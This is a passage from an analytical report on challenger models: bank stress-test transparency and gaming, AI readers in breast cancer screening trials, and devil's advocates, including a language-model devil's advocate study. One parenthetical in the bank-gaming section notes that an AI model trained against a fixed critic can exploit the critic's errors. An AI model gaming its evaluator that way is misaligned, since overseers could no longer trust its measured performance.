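The right-hand column depends on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew how far house prices would fall. OFHEO's scenario copied prices in a group of south-central states from 1984 to 1993, which fell 11% from peak to trough. The national fall was almost 18%. Frame and colleagues don't consider that difference a flaw in itself, because a test severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it was worth. They are more critical of the scenario's timing, because prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are most likely to default.

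The extra variables involve some hindsight too, since credit scores weren't in wide use when OFHEO built its model. The most conservative comparison is therefore between the published model and the same model with fresh data. Fresh data alone would have given OFHEO a warning three quarters earlier, which is useful but late. A sudden demand for capital at the end of 2007 would have made mortgages harder to get in the middle of a housing slump.

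Part of the delay came from a different assumption in OFHEO's test, that the companies would make no new loans. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised against adding future loans because any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative".

### Why nobody updated the model

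Frame and his colleagues show that the model was out of date and that this delayed the warning. They are more tentative about why it stayed out of date. The 1992 law required a test that anyone with the right data could reproduce, and OFHEO took this to mean publishing every equation and parameter. OFHEO then had to propose any significant change, allow time for public comment and publish again.

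But OFHEO was also politically weak. It relied on Congress for its annual budget, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. A provision in its 2005 budget made funding conditional on replacing its director. A regulator in that position might have neglected a secret model too, so this one case can't show how much of the neglect was due to publishing the model.

There is even less evidence that the companies exploited the model. Frame and his colleagues write that full disclosure "would have allowed them" to take risks that the model captured poorly, but they didn't test whether the companies favoured loans whose risk it underestimated. The changes in lending they found were fairly modest. For example, the 10th-percentile credit score of new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007.

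The companies also had little to gain from lowering their stress test result. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its separate legal minimum was between 3% and 4.5%, so lowering the test requirement would not have freed any capital. OFHEO's test is therefore good evidence of what happens when a challenger becomes outdated, but weak evidence of gaming.

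### The case for publishing the Fed's models

The Fed used to publish its scenario each February and a description of its methods each year, but not the full models. In December 2024 bank trade associations sued, arguing that the public should be able to comment on models and scenarios before the Fed used them to set requirements. That month the Fed announced that it would propose such a process, and in October 2025 it did, releasing comprehensive documentation of the models. It proposed to publish the documentation every year and to invite comments on each year's scenarios and any material change to the models. It also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations, which would have brought it closer to OFHEO's approach.

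Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had taken a lawsuit. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that she criticised the tests for limited transparency, large swings from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process". The lack of an appeals process matters because the Fed judges disputes about its own estimates. A bank can't argue effectively that a model is wrong if it doesn't know the model's assumptions. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large banks, also points to research in which different modelling assumptions produced significantly different results. The Fed should offer some public defence of its assumptions if a reasonable analyst could have reached another figure.

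Publication can also expose simple errors. An outsider with access to JPMorgan's spreadsheet could have noticed that it divided by a sum instead of an average. The Fed also expects banks to plan better and lend more if they understand the capital cost of each business line.

But making a model public exposes its errors only if people want to find them. OFHEO's model was public for years, and the companies best able to see that it was out of date benefited from leaving it alone.

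### Barr's objections

Barr voted against the October proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he warned that public comment could become a "one-way ratchet", because banks will object to anything that raises their requirements but not to anything that lowers them.

This could happen even if every objection were correct. Suppose a model contains ten errors. Five overstate a bank's losses by $1 billion each and five understate them by the same amount, so they cancel out. The bank reports the five overstatements and the Fed fixes them. The model now has half as many errors, but it understates the bank's losses by $5 billion. To prevent this, the Fed needs other people to look for the five understatements. Academics and advocacy groups can read the equations, but they don't have the detailed loan data that would reveal many of the mistakes.

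Barr also expected the comment process to slow changes to the models, as he thinks happened at OFHEO. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when new ones could reflect public comments. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), writing that the stagnation he had predicted was "occurring today". One transitional year is too little evidence for that conclusion, but the freeze did have a drawback, because the test the Fed ran in June did not change any bank's buffer. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the test showed the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since 2020. Since the models had hardly changed, the banks must have been in better condition or the scenario milder.

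Barr also calculated that the Fed's proposed changes to its credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase would come from revising the models, not from publishing them. The Fed expected a new revenue model to offset most of it. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

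### Gaming with and without the equations

Banks have already gamed the test without knowing the Fed's equations. Barr says some bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the contracts would have expired and the banks would have had to buy new ones just as the price soared, so the hedges protected them mainly in the test.

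Both sides can use this example. It confirms that banks will pay to improve their stress test results without becoming much safer. But keeping the models secret didn't stop them, because they only needed to know what sort of recession the Fed would choose. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice by using their judgment.

A bank that can see the Fed's equations can also shift toward loans whose losses it thinks the model underestimates. Suppose a bank expects two kinds of loan to lose 6% in a recession, but the Fed's model projects 6% for one and 3% for the other. Moving $10 billion from the first kind to the second lowers the bank's projected losses by $300 million without changing its real risk. (An AI model that trains against a fixed critic can exploit the critic's errors in a similar way.) Barr says the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to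 estimate the effect on capital.

A bank may not need the equations if it can predict its stress test result from earlier results. While the models were still secret, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, examined the published results of four rounds of tests, starting in 2009. They found that projected losses were "nearly perfectly correlated" for banks that took part in both the 2013 and the 2014 tests. Part of their explanation, American Banker reported, was that both the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets had settled down.

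Some of that correlation is harmless. A bank that specialises in credit cards will lose a lot on them in most recessions, and it will probably still specialise in them a year later. The finding shows that a second test of much the same kind revealed little that was new, but it doesn't show that any bank manipulated its result.

It is compatible with Bowman's complaint about large swings. If a harsher scenario raises every bank's projected losses by half, the losses still correlate perfectly with the previous year's, but every bank needs more capital. Bowman was also describing the tests' whole history, including the years since 2020, in which results have fed directly into capital requirements.

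### A model monoculture

Barr's most general objection is that publication could make the banks' own models worse challengers. If the Fed's model determines the capital requirement and everyone can run it, a bank may spend less on its own analysis and use the Fed's model to manage its business. Barr calls the result a "model monoculture". Banks would overlook the same risks as the Fed, and they might crowd into assets whose risks its model underestimates, so a loss could hurt many banks at once rather than just one.

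When banks copy the Fed's model, this convergence can leave more dangers undetected even if each bank's forecasts improve. If the Fed's model misses 20% of emerging dangers and a bank's weaker model independently misses 30%, both miss only 6%. If the bank switches to the Fed's model, it will miss fewer dangers itself, but the share that both miss will rise to 20%.

It is uncertain how far banks would rely on a regulator's formula. They need their own models to price loans, and a bank that lends according to the regulator's formula will lose money where the formula is wrong. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had less reason to worry about such losses, since investors assumed the government would rescue them. Frame and colleagues think this assumption, together with the published test, reduced the companies' incentive to invest in risk management, but they didn't measure the effect. The monoculture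 argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how large the danger is for banks.

### The final rule

On September 30, 2026, the Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr cast the only vote against. The fullest news account is Bao (2026), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two annual results.

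The Fed responded to the charge that it was weakening the test by saying that overall capital requirements will not change materially. Bowman argued that the changes protect the test's resilience by keeping it transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk, and that they will give the public more assurance that requirements reflect the risks banks take. This response addresses the concern about capital better than the concern about gaming, because a requirement that is correct for today's portfolios can become too low once banks rearrange them. Barr still expected the changes to weaken both the test and the banks significantly.

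The Fed expects the year-to-year volatility of requirements to fall by about half, which is roughly what averaging alone would achieve. Under the new method, a buffer changes by half the difference between the latest result and the one from two years before. If results move up and down without a trend, the typical change is half as large as before. Buffers also respond more slowly. When a bank's result rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, its buffer rises to 4% in the first year and 5% in the second.

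Banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever produces the larger loss. This may make the test harder to game, because a hedge against one shock doesn't help if the other does more damage. But a bank that knows both shocks in advance can try to hedge both.

The Fed also avoided one of OFHEO's difficulties by limiting comment to major model changes. Banking associations had asked it to consult on all of them, according to a release reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*. The Fed should still be able to make small updates quickly, but the most important updates are rarely small. Fresh data would have more than tripled the projected losses of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by the time of their collapse, a change that would surely count as major.

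Barr would rather separate the test from the capital requirement. Under his plan, the Fed would raise fixed requirements to compensate, keep its models private and use the tests to look for weaknesses. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, made a similar argument after the vote. Banks would have less reason to game a test that no longer set their capital, but they could also ignore it more easily. Barr concedes that fixed requirements would fit individual banks less well, and he would let the Fed impose special ones in exceptional cases. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, said his plan would "abandon" progress towards transparency, Banking Dive reported.

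### Secrecy, updating and varied scenarios

Keeping the model secret mainly protects against people who would search it for mistakes and build a portfolio around them. It also makes the model harder to copy. This protection wears off as results accumulate, because banks can compare each year's projected losses with their own portfolios and work out roughly how the model treats them. Secrecy about the scenario is easier to renew than secrecy about a model that stays in use for years. If the Fed tests balance sheets from a date before it releases the scenario, banks can't rearrange them for that particular recession.

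Updating a model protects against changes such as the growing risk of large mortgages, which OFHEO's model missed. It can also limit gaming, but only after the fact. If banks shift heavily into loans whose risk a model underestimates, the resulting defaults will eventually appear in the data and raise the model's estimates. With a seven-year window like the one Frame and his colleagues used, several years of older, safer loans would at first dilute the effect of those defaults.

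Varied scenarios protect against hedges and portfolios that suit only one kind of recession. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more of them to make the results informative again, and while Barr was vice chair the Fed tried several that had no effect on capital requirements. One combined recession with inflation, and another assumed that large non-bank trading partners failed. But a new scenario can't correct a model that misjudges the loans. Even if given the actual fall in house prices, OFHEO's original model would not have projected losses above the legal minimum until the last quarter of 2007.

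## Second readers in breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes find out whether they were right about individual women, and they find out sooner than a bank regulator, which may wait years for a recession to test its model of bank losses. If the readers of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, see something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer. If they see nothing, most cancers they missed will eventually cause symptoms or show up at her next screening, two years later in the Netherlands and three in Britain. Doctors call a cancer found between two screening rounds an interval cancer.

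Unlike a lender, a screening programme eventually learns how most of its decisions turned out, whichever way it decided. Some doubt remains, because a cancer that appears two years later may not have been visible at screening, and some cancers that screening finds would never have harmed the woman.

### Two readers and an arbitrator

In most European programmes, two people read each mammogram. They are usually radiologists, though Britain also uses specially trained radiographers. The first reader is in effect the incumbent and the second the challenger. If they disagree, a third reader or a small consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall, so that they recall fewer healthy women.

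*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the mammogram readings of 1.1 million English women. The two readers disagreed in only 3.5% of cases, mostly because the great majority of mammograms look normal. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed more than a third of the time.

The Dutch programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, without arbitration, so the second reader's contribution is easy to count. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings. The first reader's recalls found 616 cancers and included 2,312 women without cancer, or 3.8 false recalls per cancer. The second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false recalls, or 6.5 per cancer. It took about 1,200 second readings to find each extra cancer.

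Coolen and colleagues also traced 162 interval cancers, and the radiographers who took the images spotted six cancers that both readers had missed. So the first reader missed 250 known cancers and the second caught 82 of them, a coverage of about a third. The true coverage is higher if some of the interval cancers were invisible at screening. But 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught, so they may have been less urgent to find.

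Arbitration can limit the false referrals that a second reader adds. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, an older study, double reading with a consensus discussion led to 148 more referrals than single reading and detected 37 more cancers, or three false referrals for each additional cancer. One woman who was not referred after the discussion later had an interval cancer.

Other programmes have lost more this way. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* looked back at interval cancers in a Swiss programme. Radiologists had noticed something at the previous screening in 26% of them and investigated 13.5%, so consensus meetings had dismissed about one in eight. These were objections from human readers, which is worth remembering when the objection comes from a machine. (Looking again at the old images, radiologists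 found no abnormality at all in 69% of the interval cancers.)

### Replacing, sorting and adding

An AI system can replace the second reader in this arrangement, or it can score every mammogram so that only the riskier ones get two human readers. It can also join the two radiologists as a third reader and send the cases it flags to arbitration.

The Swedish trial MASAI tested using an AI system to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The system scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also saw the system's marks on suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000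 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of 20%, the margin the investigators had chosen in advance, but doesn't establish a decrease.

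Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. The rise in sensitivity probably came mostly from finding cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Finding the extra cancers early may still have saved lives, since some would have grown by the next round, but we can't yet tell how many from the trial.

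MASAI also can't show how radiologists treat an objection from the AI, because they saw its marks while forming their own opinions. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists could see all three verdicts and the AI's marks. Because every woman had all three readings, the investigators could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

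| Readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

On these figures the AI was a good replacement for the second reader, and as a third reader it found 19 more cancers but led to 87 more recalls. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. This result is the most striking but also the least secure, because the consensus radiologists often knew that a colleague had flagged the same mammogram, and they would not have that help if the AI worked alone.

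Replacing the second human reader with AI reduces the reading people do but increases arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested this on past NHS screenings. The number of human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, and the number of arbitration readings rose by 60%. Total reading time fell by about a third, but much more depended on the people who settle disagreements.

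### When only the AI objects

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) sorted the flagged mammograms of 54,991 women in the trial by who had flagged them.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
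| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

In each of the first two rows, only one of the three readers flagged the woman. The consensus radiologists were three times as likely to recall her if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI, yet the women they recalled after a flag from the AI alone were over six times as likely to have cancer. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two radiologists had found nothing "nudged" the meeting towards dismissing the AI. That may be part of the explanation, but when only one radiologist flagged a woman, two readers had also found nothing, and one of them was the AI.

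The table doesn't prove that the radiologists held the AI to a stricter standard. Suppose they recall anyone whose risk they put above 2%. Many of their colleagues' flags might look like a 3% risk, while most of the AI's look harmless and a few look alarming once someone points them out. Applying the same standard to both, the radiologists would then recall a smaller share of the patients flagged by the AI than of those flagged by colleagues, but find cancer in a larger share of those they recalled. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes a similar caution from the investigators, who wrote that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

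The meeting dismissed about 1,800 flags from the AI alone and 1,600 from a single radiologist, and the number of cancers among them would settle the matter. The investigators planned to count the interval cancers in both groups but don't seem to have published the result yet.

Studies from Germany and Scotland help a little. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a different AI system to two radiologists for 15,356 German women. At first sight their result contradicts the Swedish one, since 6.7% of the women recalled on the AI's word alone had cancer, compared with 15.2% of those whom radiologists had flagged. But the second group includes women whom the AI had flagged too, and most of the cancers were among them. Subtracting those gives a comparison like the Swedish one:

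| Study | Who flagged | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 22 |
| | One or both radiologists only | 2,487 | 25% | 18 | 2.9 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | AI only | 861 | 17% | 10 | 6.7 |
| | One or both radiologists only | 1,041 | 40% | 13 | 3.1 |

The German meetings were also more likely to recall a woman when a human reader had flagged her scan than when the AI had. The yield from the AI's flags was again higher, but by a much smaller margin and with few cancers in either group.

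*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The researchers released the AI's opinion only after the ordinary decision was final, and only if the AI disagreed with a decision not to recall. This happened 1,345 times. Arbitrators recalled 55 of these women, or 4.1%, and 11 had cancer. Arbitrators had considered and dismissed four of those 11 cases before they saw the AI's objection.

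Across the three studies, the share of AI-only flags that led to a recall ranged from 4.1% to 17%, but the share that led to a cancer diagnosis was about 1% in each. The AI systems, thresholds and populations all differed, so the similar cancer rates could be a coincidence. Still, they give no sign that the German meetings, which recalled women more readily, found many cancers that stricter meetings would have missed. They also raise the possibility that the Swedish radiologists' main error was to trust each other too much. Among mammograms that both radiologists flagged but the AI did not, the meetings recalled 360 women and found nine cancers.

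### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms so that they didn't have to wait for interval cancers to appear. Their team, which included Google staff, had the screenings of 50,000 women at two London centres and knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months. They replaced the original second reader's verdict with that of Google's AI system. Then 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. Some cases came from the new arrangement and some from the original one with two human readers.

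Two human readers and one human reader working with the AI performed about equally well after arbitration, but not before it. The study included 371 women whose cancers the programme had missed and who were diagnosed later, either between screening rounds or at the next one. The two human readers had flagged 51 of these women, while the human and the AI had flagged 124. Arbitrators then upheld 21 of the 51 flags and 31 of the 124. Using the AI therefore put 73 more early cancers before the arbitrators, who upheld only ten more.

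The AI's flags were the same before and after arbitration, so the drop from 124 to 31 was due to the arbitrators' decisions. Counting only final decisions in a trial would lead one to conclude that the AI hardly detects cancer any earlier than a human reader does. Likewise, the 4.6% recall rate in Stockholm reflects how the consensus meeting treated the AI's flags. To judge the AI itself, one has to compare everything it flagged with what later happened to the women, including those the arbitrators decided not to recall.

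The arbitrators were right to dismiss most of the AI's flags, just as most of the objections in the opening example of 1,000 proposals deserved dismissal. Across all types of cancer, they overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or soon would, and on 2,307 who did not. If they had deferred to the AI in all these cases, they would have found at most one more cancer for every 25 additional false recalls, a far worse rate than the Dutch second reader's one for every 6.5.

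The 93 also include cases in which the AI was right by luck. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had judged the objection correctly. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with harmless spots, which may have made the correct mark easier to ignore. In the remaining four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had found only one. So a little over half of the 84 objections had a sound basis, and a better adjudicator might have upheld them.

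The arbitrators could compare some mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI didn't analyse. Earlier mammograms were available for three quarters of the dismissed cancers, against about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. In Aberdeen, too, the most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the area had looked the same at the previous screening. De Vries and colleagues recorded this reason in 54% of dismissals. It is usually a good reason, since harmless features tend not to change, but it will fail for a slow-growing cancer that was already there at the previous screening.

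Arbitrators can also decide too hastily, though this is hard to show. Almost two thirds of the Aberdeen reviews took 30 seconds or less, and fewer than 1% of these led to a recall, compared with 17% of the reviews that took one to two minutes. Haste may not explain the difference, because an obviously harmless mark takes little time to dismiss. Three of the 11 cancers were in the quickest group.

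Arbitrators in London also dismissed human readers' objections. Without AI, they dismissed 30 of the 51 early cancers (59%), compared with 75% with AI. Distrust of the AI can therefore explain only some of the dismissals. Early cancers are faint, and two readers who must agree on a recall will often dismiss a faint sign.

Radiologists are likely to take an AI's objections more seriously when it objects less often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examined a system in Germany that showed an alert if a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the system rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls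 and 204 cancer diagnoses.

So about 9% of the alerts ended in a diagnosis, compared with 1% of the AI-only flags in the other studies. This comparison somewhat overstates the alerts' advantage, because the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same women. Still, the system raised alerts on less than 2% of mammograms, and radiologists accepted about half of the alerts even though doing so meant admitting an oversight. Eisemann and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected later had cancer, so it is unclear whether half was the right proportion.

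### Seeing the other reader's verdict

All these studies of AI-only flags depend on readers who formed their opinions separately. Many English centres don't require this even of human readers. The software can hide the first reader's decision from the second, but it did so for only 34% of women in Cooper and colleagues' data.

Seeing the first reader's decision affected second readers only when the first wanted a recall. At a woman's first screening, a second reader who knew that the first wanted a recall agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for one who didn't know. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, the second asked for a recall in 2.3% of cases, whether or not they knew the first reader's decision. Perhaps a reader who knows that a colleague wants a recall looks again at the suspicious spot, or doesn't want to overrule the colleague.

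At many centres, a case skips arbitration if both readers agree, so second readers who defer to the first send some healthy women straight to a recall. When the first verdict was hidden from the second reader, centres recalled 3.96% of women instead of 4.16% and found cancer in 22.1% of those they recalled instead of 20.6%. The number of cancers found was about the same. Hiding the verdict can't explain all of the difference in recalls, because the first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier verdict to see. But the pattern held at six centres that used both methods.

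Blinding may matter more when nobody arbitrates disagreements between readers. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which the programme caught 83% of cancers when readers were blinded and 76% when they were not, though blinding also led to more biopsies on healthy women.

An AI's verdict can sway a reader in either direction. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI support:

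| | Cancers missed, of 379 | False flags, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 61 | 126 |
| Radiologists with AI | 84 | 57 |
| AI alone | 118 | 15 |

With AI support, the radiologists' results moved about halfway towards the AI's own. They raised fewer than half as many false alarms but missed 23 more cancers. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so the same shift in rates would spare many women a false alarm for each extra cancer missed, and some programmes would accept that trade-off.

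Showing the AI's score first is a worse trade-off if the radiologist is there to check the AI. A radiologist who sees a low score and looks less carefully will tend to miss the same cancers as the AI, so the two converge within a single reading. Hiding the score until the radiologist has committed to a verdict prevents this. ScreenTrustCAD did so, and Eisemann and colleagues' alert system held back its warnings in the same way.

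Arbitrators are harder to blind, because they need to see what the objection is about. Warren and colleagues couldn't hide from arbitrators which marks were the AI's, because those were on the images and the human readers' were on paper. A screening programme could redraw all the marks in the same style and leave out who made them. If arbitrators then recalled the cases flagged by the AI as often as those flagged by human readers, distrust would explain most of the gap in Stockholm. If they still dismissed more of the AI's cases, the signs it flags really are harder to see, and hiding the source would do little to help arbitrators catch those cancers.

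## Devil's advocates and warning models for human decision-makers

Disagreement sometimes arises naturally when radiologists read the same mammogram separately. A committee choosing a strategy or a new colleague often hears no objections, because its members talk to each other from the start and settle on a favourite early. One old remedy is to appoint someone to object.

The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, for example by claiming that their reported miracles were fraudulent. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Church eliminated the traditional post in 1983 but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Unlike the old devil's advocates, Hitchens believed what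 he argued, and there is some evidence that this matters.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Management researchers have tested two kinds of organised opposition. A devil's advocate criticises the favoured plan, while in dialectical inquiry the critic also argues for a rival plan. Researchers usually compare these with an "expert" approach, in which managers rely on their specialists' analyses and proposals. In one experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read about a company, received one of these treatments in writing or on videotape, and recommended a strategy.

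Early results on devil's advocacy conflicted. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, and found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't (reported in De Dreu and Weingart, 2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later wrote that both techniques had improved group performance compared with the expert approach. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, where each team member held a clue that the others lacked, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction.

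So an appointed critic can be better than none. In two experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth examined whether such a critic is as good as a colleague who really disagrees.

In the first, groups of four chose how much compensation to award in a personal injury claim, in steps of $75,000 up to more than $525,000. They sat at one table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but had been written in advance by the experimenters. Two of these colleagues always agreed with the participant. In some groups the third agreed too, and in others the third argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the colleague's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but were told that the experimenter had asked the colleague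 to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position. Nemeth concludes in Spirituality & Health that role-played dissent helps people convince themselves they were right all along. But she compares it with sincere dissent, which may have made people less one-sided while the devil's advocate left them unchanged. To show that a devil's advocate hardens opinions, one would also have to find that people who faced one listed more thoughts supporting their own position than people in groups where everybody agreed.

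Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what people knew about a devil's advocate's own views. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same objections in every group that had a dissenter. Some groups didn't know what the devil's advocate thought, some knew she disagreed with her own arguments, and some knew she believed them. What they knew made no difference to the number or quality of the solutions they proposed afterwards. Only people who had faced a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones.

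The most informative groups knew that the devil's advocate believed her arguments. They heard the same arguments as the groups with a sincere dissenter and knew as much about the speaker's opinion. The only difference was that an experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to speak, so the role itself seems to have weakened her effect. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind, a point she repeats in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. People may also treat the exercise as a chance to practise their replies.

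Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas rather than whether decisions were correct, so they don't contradict Schwenk. A devil's advocate can improve a decision by pointing out a flaw, even if nobody becomes more open-minded. There is also evidence that real disagreement improves decisions. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which teams did better when their members began the discussion preferring different options. This is hard to apply in practice because nobody can order a unanimous committee to disagree sincerely.

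Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent devil's advocate office after the 1973 war took it by surprise. The Agranat Commission, which investigated that failure, had recommended the office, but it has since shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*. In September 2023 its head disputed the prevailing view that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report, lists his warnings: notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, a speech on September 26 and a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. This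 account rests on a letter he wrote two months after the attack of October 7, and the argument he describes was about Hamas's motives, not a particular plan or date. Senior officers may have discounted it because objecting was his job. But sincere dissent was evidently not enough either. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, also warned senior officers that Hamas had a plan that was no longer "only on paper", though nobody had assigned the sergeant to dissent. The US research institute IDA quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

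### Language models as devil's advocates

People who play devil's advocate may worry about their standing in the group and argue half-heartedly for a position they don't hold. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, hoped that a language model would avoid both problems. They asked groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant made a prediction alone, then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp and discussed the case with the group. Each group decided its answer by majority vote.

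RiskComp was right 66% of the time in testing. But the researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of its training data, and for them it was right only 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in four different ways. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority opinion, and it either asked critical questions at the start or took part throughout. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference to how appropriately groups relied on RiskComp. Arguing against RiskComp throughout the discussion helped significantly, but mainly with the kinds of defendant RiskComp was trained on. Groups presumably needed a challenger most with other kinds of defendant, where RiskComp's predictions were more like guesses, but the clearest effect there was marginal. Groups that heard only opening questions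 about RiskComp's prediction became slightly less likely to reject its advice when it was right.

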